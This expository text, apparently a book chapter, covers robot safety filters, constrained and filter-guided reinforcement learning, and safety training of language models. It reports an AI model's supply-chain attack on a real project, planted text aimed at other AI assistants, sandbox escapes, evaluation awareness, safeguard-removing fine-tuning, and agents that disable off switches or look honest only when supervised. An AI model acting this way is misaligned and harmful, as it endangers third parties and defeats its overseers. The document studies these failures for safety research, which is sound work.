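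A walking robot often can't stop on the spot, even with the power on. Pratt, Carff and colleagues (2006) showed why in *Capture Point*. In a simple model, the robot's mass stays at a constant height z and moves forward at speed v. To stop, the robot has to put its foot v√(z/g) ahead of its centre of mass, where g is gravitational acceleration. With the mass 0.9 metres up and a speed of 1 m/s, that point is 30 centimetres ahead. If the point is beyond the robot's toes, the robot has to take another step before it can stop. Its safe set therefore depends on where it can step, and at the top of a staircase it may have nowhere to put its foot.

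Machinery standards define three ways of stopping. A category 0 stop removes power immediately. A category 1 stop keeps the power on until the machine has come to rest under control. A category 2 stop also brings the machine to rest under control, but leaves the power on afterwards. For a walking robot, category 1 could mean crouching or sitting down before the motors switch off. Agility Robotics added a category 1 stop to its two-legged robot Digit in 2025.

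The emerging standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. It has to replace the assumption that a machine without power is safe. In its place, it needs requirements for reaching a stable posture and for protecting people when the robot falls anyway. A controlled stop depends on the battery, motors, balance sensors and software all working for another second or two, so parts that used to matter only for performance now matter for safety too.

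Sitting down also requires more space. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 m/s. If a robot takes two seconds to sit down and could fall 1.7 metres in any direction, it should begin when someone is still about 4.9 metres away (2 × 1.6 + 1.7). An arm that stops in 0.3 seconds needs only about half a metre beyond its reach. The next section covers a humanoid that researchers trained to stay safe without a filter.

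### Language-guided robots and their low-level controllers

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces a robot's movements. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, takes about a quarter of a second to turn an image into commands, which it sends in batches so that the robot receives 50 a second. That delay is short enough for folding paper but too long for balancing. In the walking model above, an uncorrected error grows by a factor of e^(t/0.3) in t seconds, so it would more than double before the robot could respond.

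Designers therefore leave balance to a faster controller on the robot. The low-level safety controllers that Google DeepMind describes connecting to its models are overrides in the usual sense. They are specific to each robot, and they prevent collisions, limit contact forces and keep a mobile robot stable.

Monitors that check distance, force and balance don't prevent harms that don't depend on these. For example, a force limit doesn't prevent a robot from gently pouring bleach into a saucepan. The model might refuse the instruction, as language models do, but once the robot is carrying the open bottle, refusing is of little use unless the robot can also put the bottle down safely.

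For harms like these, the monitor usually has to learn from images, as it did for the robot arm and the bag of sweets. Nakamura and colleagues found that smoothing the monitor's output was only part of the solution. A monitor trained only on the fallback's movements had few examples of a robot grasping or dragging the bag to learn from, so it was inaccurate on the actions it had to correct. They added movements from the task policy to its training data, which improved the filter but tied it to that policy.

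## Training safety into the policy

A robot that never tried to tip the bag of sweets would need no monitor to stop it. Developers can train a policy towards this behaviour by changing the rewards, corrections and data. They can do this quite precisely for controllers, because a formula often defines the harm. Nobody has such a formula for most of what a language model does, and checking whether the training worked is also harder.

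### A limit on average harm

The standard approach in reinforcement learning is to give the learner a cost as well as a reward. Let J_r(π) be the average total reward per run under the policy π, and J_c(π) the average total cost, where a collision might cost 1 and everything else 0. Constrained reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that solves

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where d is the average harm that the designers will accept. Most training algorithms can only push a single number upwards, so researchers usually work with the Lagrangian form of the problem:

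min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d) ].

Here λ is the amount of reward deducted for each unit of cost. A primal-dual algorithm improves the policy with λ held fixed, then raises λ if the average cost is above d and lowers it (never below zero) if the average cost is below d.

Suppose a car can learn three styles of driving. Careful driving earns 80 points per trip and leads to a collision on 0.2% of trips. Brisk driving earns 90 points with collisions on 1% of trips, and fast driving earns 100 with collisions on 3%. Fast driving has the highest average score if the penalty for a collision is below 500 points, brisk driving if it is between 500 and 1,250, and careful driving if it is higher. With the collision limit d set at 1%, the penalty settles between 500 and 1,250 points and the car learns to drive briskly.

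The car now meets its constraint with one collision in every 100 trips, or 10,000 in a million. The constraint limits only the average rate, not which trips end in a collision. If 1% of trips take place in fog, a policy that crashes on every foggy trip and no others meets the constraint exactly. A bound on the average is therefore a much weaker guarantee than a verified override provides, since the override's guarantee covers every run within its assumptions.

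Lowering d has limited benefit because training has to estimate the cost from the runs it sees. Suppose the designers allow one collision in a million trips, and the algorithm updates λ after every batch of 10,000 trips. A policy exactly at the limit will complete about 99 batches out of 100 without a collision. λ drifts down during those batches and jumps when a collision happens, so it is a poor guide to how the policy should change. Miller and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing a very large penalty in advance.

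A filter gives a learner much more feedback than crashes alone, because it can evaluate every action in every state, including the many dangerous actions that happen not to end in a crash.

### Training with a filter, then removing it

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a barrier filter in this way. While the policy trains in simulation, it proposes a velocity v, and the filter checks whether

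∇h·v ≥ −αh.

As before, h is a barrier function, here the distance to the nearest obstacle, and α sets how fast the robot may approach. If the proposal fails the check, the filter substitutes the closest velocity that passes:

v_safe = v + (−αh − ∇h·v)·∇h / ‖∇h‖².

Because this is a formula rather than an optimisation problem to solve at each step, it runs fast enough for thousands of simulated robots at once.

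The filter alone would keep the robot safe during training but would give the policy little reason to change. Yang and colleagues therefore add a safety term to the reward:

min(∇h·v + αh, 0) + exp(−‖v − v_safe‖²/σ²) − 1.

The term is zero if the proposal passes and negative if it doesn't. Its first part penalises larger violations more heavily. The second penalises larger corrections more heavily but never falls below −1, which keeps it from dominating the rest of the reward.

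Both parts of the safety term depend on the velocity the policy proposed, not on what the robot then did. Suppose the robot is half a metre from an obstacle with α = 1 per second, so that it may approach at 0.5 m/s, and the policy proposes 1.5 m/s. The filter cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s and the robot does not collide, but with σ = 0.5 the safety term is still −1 − 0.98 = −1.98. The researchers multiplied this term by 100 in their navigation task, so the policy loses 198 points for the proposal in a step where heading for the goal at full speed earns 20. An actual collision subtracts only one point, so the policy learns almost entirely from the velocities it proposes.

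Yang and colleagues also prove that the filter, whose condition is derived for continuous time, still works in a simulator that moves in small steps, with an error that shrinks to zero as the steps get shorter. The theorem applies only while the filter is in place, and the evidence that the robot is safe without it comes from tests.

The main test used a simple simulated robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table gives its success rate in 1,000 random environments.

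| What training included | Tested with the filter | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

Most of the internalised safety seems to come from the reward. The policy trained with both the reward and the filter beat the one trained with only the reward by 0.8 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance in 1,000 environments. The filter made training safe and sped up learning. It also seems to have helped when the researchers added random disturbances to the robot's motion. The policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7% of environments without its filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward-only policy.

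The filter-only policy did worse without its filter than a policy that had never had one, an example of the dependence discussed in the next section. Even the best policy failed about seven times as often without the filter as with it (7.3% versus 1.0%). Training taught the robot a great deal but did not make the filter redundant.

Yang and colleagues then trained a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran it without a filter, because a humanoid has little computing time to spare and its estimate of its own state is noisy. The policy set the positions of 12 leg joints 50 times a second. In the first task, the robot located obstacles with a depth camera and had to avoid them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It slowed down or changed direction by itself.

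The second task was climbing stairs, where the danger is catching a toe on the next step. Here h was the distance from the moving foot to an imaginary wall at that step. The robot could not see the stairs and had to sense them through its joints and balance. It climbed wooden steps 14 centimetres high, and concrete ones outdoors. On steps 30 centimetres high, a policy trained without the safety terms clipped the edge and stumbled, while the robot with the safety training went up and down. The policy had no further training on the real machine. These demonstrations do not measure a failure rate, but they show that the learned behaviour can carry over from simulation to hardware.

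### Alternating between imitation and correction

Designers who add a safety term to the reward must decide how much weight to give it. In *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, Cao and Borrelli (2026) study this problem for networks that learn by copying an expert's actions, some of which are unsafe.

Suppose the expert chooses the action 2 in some state, but only actions up to 1 are safe. Training with a penalty of weight λ minimises

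½(u − 2)² + ½λ(u − 1)²,

and the minimum is at u = 1 + 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 10 the network learns 1.09, which is still unsafe. No finite weight brings it all the way to 1, because the penalty's pull disappears at the edge of the safe set while the pull towards the expert doesn't. A larger weight gets closer, but it also forces training to take smaller steps to remain stable.

Cao and Borrelli separate imitating the expert from satisfying the safety filter. Each round of training takes one step towards the expert's actions, then several steps towards the nearest actions that the filter would accept. The network then drives without the filter at run time. If each safety step halves the remaining excess, seven of them leave less than 1% of it. If the number of safety steps per round grows as the logarithm of the number of rounds, the excess tends to zero under certain conditions. The corrected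 actions have to be recomputed as the network changes, because a finite network may be unable to reproduce a fixed set of them exactly.

The main experiment used a simulated race car on an L-shaped track. A run counted as a violation if the car strayed too far from the centreline or pointed more than 90 degrees away from the direction of the track.

| Method | Runs with a violation | Mean lap time |
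|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Copying the expert's filtered actions | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Penalty of weight 10 | 20.7% | 5.209 s |
| Penalty at its best weight, 0.1 | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Primal-dual, two settings | 12.8% and 15.6% | 5.178 s and 5.201 s |
| Alternating steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |
| Expert with a filter at run time | none in 120 | 5.219 s |

The methods in the primal-dual rows adjust the penalty's weight during training, as the Lagrangian method does, but here they gained almost nothing over plain copying. As the second row shows, a network that copies only safe actions can still leave the track, because small copying errors lead it into states where it has no good example to follow.

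Alternating steps matched the lap time of plain copying with about a fifteenth of the violations. The theory does not explain this result, because it assumes that most states need correcting, and the filter corrected the race car in only 6% to 7.5% of them. Cao and Borrelli traced the gain to the training data. During training, the expert labels the states that the learner visits, and a learner that has had early safety corrections visits safer states. When they trained fresh networks by plain copying on the data from an alternating run, 3.6% of runs had a violation, compared with 31% when they used the data from a plain run.

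The results also varied between training runs. Of the six networks trained with alternating steps, four had no violations in 120 test runs each, one had two and one had five. A clean record over 120 runs is consistent with a violation rate of up to 2.5%, but developers who had trained only one of those four networks might have concluded that the problem was solved. Even the theory covers only the states in the training data, and Cao and Borrelli recommend keeping a filter as a fallback.

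### Preferences and written rules

Both methods need a filter that can identify safe actions. Usually no such filter exists for open-ended requests to a language model, so developers train the model on judgements instead.

In preference training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request. A separate network learns to give each answer a score s, chosen so that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(s(B) − s(A))).

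An answer that scores two points higher should win 88% of comparisons. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers with higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If the people comparing answers prefer refusing over giving instructions for making a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse requests for them.

This training also optimises an average. Developers can score helpfulness and harm separately and limit the harm score, but the limit applies to the average answer, as it did to the average trip. The score is also only as good as the comparisons. A judge who sees a finished answer may miss a subtle flaw, and can't see what someone later does with the answer.

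Comparisons do not include the reason one answer is better, so developers can write down rules and train the model to reason from them. Typically the model is given the rules during training, works out which apply to a request and answers. A grader checks the answer against the rules, and training reinforces the answers that comply. After training, the model should apply the rules without being given the text. Written rules can cover cases that no comparison included, and outsiders can read and criticise them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a constitution of this kind. One of its rules, which cheema (2026) quotes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, is that Claude should behave the same whether or not it thinks someone is testing it, since it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

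A model may be able to state such a rule and apply it correctly to an example, and still break it halfway through a long task.

### Leaving out dangerous material

Developers can also try to make a model unable to do harm by removing dangerous material from its training data. This matters most when anyone can download the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the network). Someone who runs a model on their own computer can delete any monitor that came with it, but can't as easily add knowledge the model never acquired.

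Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026), the company removed material about cyberattacks from training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the 57.5 points the new model would otherwise have gained. The remaining 48-point gain probably came from general ability. Finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one, and Moonshot could hardly remove that skill from a model it wanted to be good at programming.

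Removing dangerous knowledge may work better where it is more separate from useful knowledge. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied open protein models and found that filtering their training data was effective and selective. However, the effect did not necessarily survive fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset.

### Knowing that an attack is harmful and attacking anyway

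In July 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The model had real internet access, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the usual cyber safeguards were off. The test therefore showed what the policy would do without those overrides. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organisations.

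The worst case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that others will use. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack by returning to the point just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model works from a summary of its earlier progress. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection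 was real. In some runs they then let the model continue, with a simulator supplying the results of its commands. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5's output more often than not described an attack as out of bounds and harmful to a real person. Its conduct did not change, however, and with all 16 additions it attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

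Five other models showed the same gap, though its size depended on the question. When asked whether an attack would do harm, six of the seven models compared often said yes and then attacked in the same situation. When asked only whether the maintainer was real, three showed a clear gap.

Part of the explanation may be that the question makes a model think about harm. When the models attacked, they had reasoned about harm to real people or systems in only 11% to 57% of runs, depending on the model. But inattention doesn't explain everything. Mythos 5 often did consider the matter and reached the convenient answer on poor evidence. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument,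 all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability is an unlikely cause. The researchers call this motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task.

Anthropic found a similar pattern in other incidents it investigated. In one, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. The recurring problems Anthropic described were a tendency to disregard evidence that the internet was real and a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

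Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. Testing this would require details of how Anthropic trained the model, but it is what one would expect if most of the training examples were short. A developer who wants to know how a model will act has to watch it act, because asking for its opinion of a case or counting its refusals of single requests does not measure that.

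### How often newer models misbehave

The researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises that offered a similar temptation. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason it gave in its reasoning. The GPT models come from OpenAI and the others from Anthropic.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
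|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two models with an attack rate of zero, only Opus 5.5 mostly cited safety as its reason for not attacking. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it saw no workable way to attack, so its zero rate may reflect limited ability more than internalised safety. A more capable model with the same inclinations might well attack, and the rate did rise with capability from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra.

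Anthropic's own tests also show a large improvement since Mythos 5. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the series, is less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain a program. In a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

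Training can evidently reduce this kind of misconduct by a factor of twelve within a few months. The remaining 3.1% is not the rate to expect in ordinary work, since the scenarios tempt the model to misbehave. But a model with an independent 3.1% chance of misbehaving in each of 100 such scenarios would have a 96% chance of misbehaving at least once.

Improvement on one hazard is also weak evidence of improvement on others. Opus 5.5 did very well in both tests, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared when tested as an agent without production safeguards. Mythos 5.1 almost never attempted the supply-chain attack, but Anthropic found it less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false.

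### When the model suspects a test

All these rates come from tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. Suppose it suspects a test in a share p of the test runs, misbehaves at rate a when it does and at rate b when it doesn't. The measured rate is then

m = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

Developers want to know b, because the model will presumably suspect a test less often in real use. In the worst case, the model never misbehaves when it is suspicious, so a = 0 and b = m/(1 − p). If m is 3.1% and the model is suspicious in 43% of runs, b is at most 5.4%, only 2.3 percentage points above m. If the model is suspicious in 96% of runs, b could be as high as 78%.

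Both percentages come from evaluations of Mythos 5.2 other than the sandbox test, so the calculation only illustrates the range. Anthropic's investigators used tools that read the model's internal activity, and in 43% of audit transcripts they linked an awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A model can consider this possibility without acting on it. It might also consider it just as often in real use, in which case the tests would be representative.

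cheema complains that Anthropic reports how often the awareness occurs but hardly estimates its effect, in either size or direction. The complaint is fair, because a high p does no damage if a and b are equal, as the constitution asks. Developers could get some idea of the difference by making the same scenario more or less realistic, or by suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion and running it again.

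The same doubt applies to the improvement between Claude models in AISI's simulated exercises. The possibility of an alignment evaluation came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of the later Claude models, which attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not say how much of the drop came from safer models and how much from models that are better at spotting this sort of test, though both probably contributed.

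A model's belief that its whole environment is fake can bias a test in the other direction, because the model may attack if it thinks nobody can be hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, so its 32% may overstate how often it would attack on the real internet. This belief does little to excuse the behaviour, since the instructions put the targets out of bounds whether or not they were real. A model can also be sure it is in a simulation and be wrong, as Mythos 5 was in July.

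### What later training can undo

Even a reliable measurement applies only to the model that the developers tested. Companies often fine-tune a general model on their own data, such as customer records or code. This changes the same weights that hold the safety training, and unless the new data includes examples of refusing or holding back, nothing in it rewards the model for continuing to do so. The safeguards can weaken even if nobody intends it. Someone who does want to remove them can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, and can also use fine-tuning to teach it what its developers left out of its training data.

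A company that offers fine-tuning only on its own servers can inspect the data, add safety examples and test the result before anyone uses it. The original developer can do none of this when others fine-tune downloaded weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, dates the public release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights to 4 November. Since then, anyone with enough computing power has been able to train the model further on the material that Moonshot removed.

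## How a learned policy responds to being overridden

An override can change a policy too, if the policy keeps learning while the override is active. The road car's driving software might learn to slow down for walls by itself, or it might learn to rely on the emergency brake. It might even learn to choose foggy streets, where the brake's sensor misses obstacles and the car can go faster. The result depends on how the learning algorithm handles actions that the override replaces.

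### The modified-action decision process

The standard model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, assumes that the system carries out whatever action the policy chooses. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, drop this assumption. Their modified-action Markov decision process adds one element to the usual states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards:

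P(a | π, s) = the probability that the system carries out action a in state s when the policy is π.

Without an override, this equals π(a | s), the policy's own probability of choosing a. A filter that forbids an action sets that action's probability to zero. Because P can depend on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who inspects the network, or simulates it elsewhere, before letting it act.

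Orseau and Armstrong had studied a narrower case in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They wanted learning algorithms that would not teach an agent to prevent or seek interruptions, and they modelled an interruption as a temporary switch to some other fixed policy. By Langlois and Everitt's account, they showed that the algorithms Q-learning and "Safe Sarsa", a modified version of Sarsa, ignore interruptions, while Sarsa itself does not. Langlois and Everitt extended the Q-learning result to any modification of the action, including those that depend on the whole policy, and also covered methods that search for a good policy directly.

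They also distinguish two ways of avoiding an override. A policy can steer towards states where the override has less effect, for example by disabling an off switch. It can also take a form that doesn't trigger the override, for example by behaving well whenever the supervisor simulates it.

### Which next action enters the update

Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward expected after the system carries out action a in state s. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward r just received plus β times the estimated value of the next state s′, where β is the discount factor. The algorithms differ in which next action a′ they use to value s′.

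| Algorithm | Target for Q(s, a) | Next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + β max Q(s′, a′) | The one with the highest estimate |
| Virtual Sarsa | r + β Q(s′, a′) | One drawn from the policy |
| Empirical Sarsa | r + β Q(s′, a′) | The one the system carries out |

Direct reward maximisation uses no such target. Evolution strategies, for instance, try many complete policies and move towards those that received the most reward. Langlois and Everitt's first proposition is that a policy maximises reward in this sense exactly when it is optimal with the override in place. Such a policy has an incentive to avoid the override in both ways if avoiding it increases reward.

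The second proposition holds for Q-learning because the Q-learning target does not contain P, and its maximum is taken over all actions, including those the override would block. The solution is therefore the policy that would be best without an override, so the agent has no incentive to avoid one. The same holds for virtual Sarsa, by the third proposition.

Empirical Sarsa falls in between. Its estimates correctly include every override from the next step onwards (the fourth proposition), but it chooses the present action as if it were certain to go through. It therefore has an incentive to steer away from supervised states but none to disguise the policy. It may also have no solution. In one example, the override replaces a particular action only if the policy chooses it with certainty. That action looks best as long as the policy sometimes chooses another, so the policy should always choose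 it. Once it does, the override replaces the action, which is then no longer best.

Langlois and Everitt illustrate the differences with a small environment. An agent chooses either a real task or a simulated one, and gets the one it chose 90% of the time. It can then complete the task as intended, exploit a flaw in the reward, or abort.

| | Complete | Exploit | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real task | 2 | 3 | −3 |
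| Simulated task | 0 | 1 | −3 |

Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor runs the agent's policy on the simulated task. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort the real task.

Q-learning values exploiting the real task at 3, the reward for doing so without being stopped. Asking for the real task therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8, and asking for the simulated one only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. So the agent asks for the real task, the supervisor catches it, and it averages 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6. Empirical Sarsa takes the forced abort into account when it values the real task. Asking for the simulated task is now better, at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, so the agent asks for that task, which is unsupervised, and exploits the flaw there. The evolution strategy found the policy with the highest average reward, which completes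 the simulated task properly and exploits the real one. It averages 2.7, whereas completing both as intended would average 1.8.

Each algorithm ended with the same policy in all 100 training runs, and virtual Sarsa and Q-learning arrived at the same one. Langlois and Everitt call this shared policy arguably the best to have, although it earns the least reward, because its failed attempts show the supervisor that the reward has a flaw. The evolved policy, by contrast, looks honest whenever the supervisor simulates it.

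Ignoring overrides also has a drawback. In another test, an agent could drink whisky on its way to a goal for a small reward, after which random actions replaced 90% of its own. Agents trained with Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, and in a separate test they left an off switch alone. Agents trained with empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Designers can get the right behaviour in both cases by choosing which action the algorithm records. If it records the action the system carried out, Q-learning ignores the replacement of actions. If it records the action the policy proposed, Q-learning treats the replacement as part of the environment and accounts for it.

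The guarantee for Q-learning holds only if the system keeps carrying out every action in every state, and many overrides break this condition. The supervisor example met it because the agent explored at random, so about 7% of its attempts to exploit the real task went through. If a filter always blocks a dangerous action, the algorithm gets no evidence about that action, and the estimate for it stays at its initial value.

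Langlois and Everitt read the two incentives off causal diagrams. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that such diagrams can mislead when one part of a system adapts to another, as could happen if engineers adjusted a monitor after seeing what the policy had learned. This problem does not affect the four propositions, because they follow from the equations.

### How dependence arises

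Engineers who put a filter around a learner often record the action that the policy proposed, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Oh and colleagues' optimality theorem for permissive filters does the same. This does not harm performance, but it means that different policies can earn the same reward. If the car's software brakes in time, the car stops at the wall. If the software keeps the throttle open and the override substitutes the same braking, the car makes the same trip and earns the same reward. Training therefore does not favour the first policy over the second, which is safe only while the override is on.

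Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, trained 880 agents to see how often dependence develops. They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and four overrides. Each override found the safe set either in advance or by simulating the fallback, and either switched to the fallback or slightly corrected the action. They trained each combination with ten random seeds, which set the network's starting weights and the chance events in training.

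The main task was to dock a simulated spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to arrive at no more than 0.2 m/s. The override enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft approached, from about 0.4 m/s at 100 metres. After training, the researchers tested each agent 100 times with the override and 100 times without. The table shows the share of successful dockings for PPO with the override that simulates the fallback and switches to it.

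| What training included | 2D, override on | 2D, override off | 3D, override on | 3D, override off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Override only | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Override and a penalty for interventions | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Penalty for speeding only | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |

Agents trained with the override clearly needed it, as their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.34 when it was turned off. But agents that had never trained with it also fell, from 0.73 to 0.27. The override seems to help any policy that goes too fast, so the fall alone doesn't show that training with the override caused the need for it. Comparing the two groups with the override off tests this, and the agents trained with it did slightly better (0.34 versus 0.27). In Yang and colleagues' CBF-RL test, by contrast, training with a filter made the policy perform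 worse without the filter than a policy trained without one.

Counting only successes can also hide an agent's dependence on the override. Agents trained without a penalty, using the override that relied on a precomputed safe set and switched to the fallback, docked in 85% of tests with the override on and 83% with it off. But with the override off, they broke the speed limit in an average of 155 out of 230 steps.

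### Chance and the size of the penalty

Hamilton and colleagues found that only some seeds produced dependent agents, and they put this down to chance without proposing a mechanism. If braking and relying on the override earn the same reward, small differences in the starting weights and early experience can decide which one the agent learns, which would explain the result. The standard deviations they cite as evidence don't show that seeds differed, because any set of tests with a 34% success rate has a standard deviation of 0.47, whether the failures come from a few bad seeds or from all of them equally.

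Other figures show how much chance matters. Training with only the speeding penalty involves no override, so the four groups of 2D agents trained this way with PPO should amount to four repeats of one experiment, but their success rates without an override ranged from 0.68 to 0.93. The table contains the best of the four, so it may overstate how well that method works. In the group with a precomputed safe set and switching, training with both the override and a penalty gave a success rate of 0.89 without the override, compared with 0.68 for the speeding penalty alone.

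Over the whole study, Hamilton and colleagues still judged the plain penalty the most effective method. One likely reason is its size. An agent lost at least 0.1 points for each step in which it broke the speed limit, but only 0.001 points for each intervention by the override. The 2D agents trained with the override and its penalty needed 108 interventions per run on average, which deducted about 0.11 points in total, while a successful docking earned 1 point. Speeding for the same number of steps would have deducted more than 10 points. The agents trained without an override also experienced the consequences of speeding, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real spacecraft.

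The same difference may explain why penalising interventions worked in 3D but not in 2D. The 3D agents trained with the override alone averaged −33 points when tested with it on. They could hardly have scored that low without many speeding penalties, so the 3D override apparently let some speeding through. Agents trained with penalties there would have received the large penalty as well as the small one. Hamilton and colleagues left the effect of the penalty's size for later work.

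The type of override also mattered. Filters that corrected the action slightly gave the largest falls, from 0.96 to 0.23 in one 2D group trained without a penalty. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that these filters keep the agent away from the boundary, so it experiences less variety. They recommend training with an override that waits until the last moment, which lets the agent explore.

### Learning from blocked actions

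The learner could instead record the override's action as if it were its own. This usually failed, though it seems a natural way to teach by example. With PPO, docking agents trained this way succeeded in at most 3% of tests, even with the override on.

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, found the same with a pendulum and two other algorithms. When the fallback's action replaced each unrecoverable one in the training data, the resulting policy proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs. When the researchers instead recorded the policy's own action with a large penalty and then ended the run safely, the resulting policy proposed no unrecoverable actions in any test run. A policy that learns only from safe actions has no evidence that the others are bad, which is also the gap in the Q-learning guarantee. The failure isn't inevitable, since Hamilton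 and colleagues' SAC agents learned to balance a pendulum from corrected actions.

Phan and colleagues built this lesson into a version of Simplex that retrains the policy during operation. The process works as follows:

1. The monitor rejects an action from which the fallback might not be able to recover, and the fallback takes over.
2. While the fallback is in control, the policy keeps proposing actions that the system doesn't carry out. A simulator works out where each would have led one step later.
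3. These examples go into the training data, with a large penalty for every action the monitor would reject, and the policy trains on them.
4. Control returns to the policy once the system is well clear of the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that the policy would not trigger the monitor again soon.

As in a latched override, the condition for returning control to the policy is stricter than the monitor's condition for letting it keep control. In the main example, a small rover drove to a target among obstacles. When the rover was moving at its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the fallback took over about 0.41 metres from an obstacle. The policy got control back once every obstacle was at least 0.81 metres away.

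The rover made 10,000 runs with the override, which intervened in 456 of them and led to about 71,000 training updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the policy without the override from 1,000 starting points. Runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further steps of ordinary training helped less, probably because they were less focused on the situations the rover met. The obstacles stayed in the same places throughout, so these figures may overstate how well the policy would do at a new site.

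The second example was a simulated artificial pancreas for people with diabetes. Its fallback could only switch off the insulin pump, because an excessive dose can't be taken back. The researchers deliberately started with a poorly trained policy, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs at first and in none after 61 updates. Both examples show safety moving from the override into the policy, but the rover's eight remaining failures are a good reason to leave the override on.

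### Keeping the filter or taking it away

*FAITH*, by Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), lets the task policy depend on a safety filter. One network learns to estimate the worst harm that will follow from an action under the best possible later behaviour, and a second learns to make unsafe proposed actions safe with as little change as possible. The task policy trains through this filter with no safety term in its reward, and the filter stays on in deployment. The reward therefore does not directly encourage the policy to act safely without the filter, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether it would.

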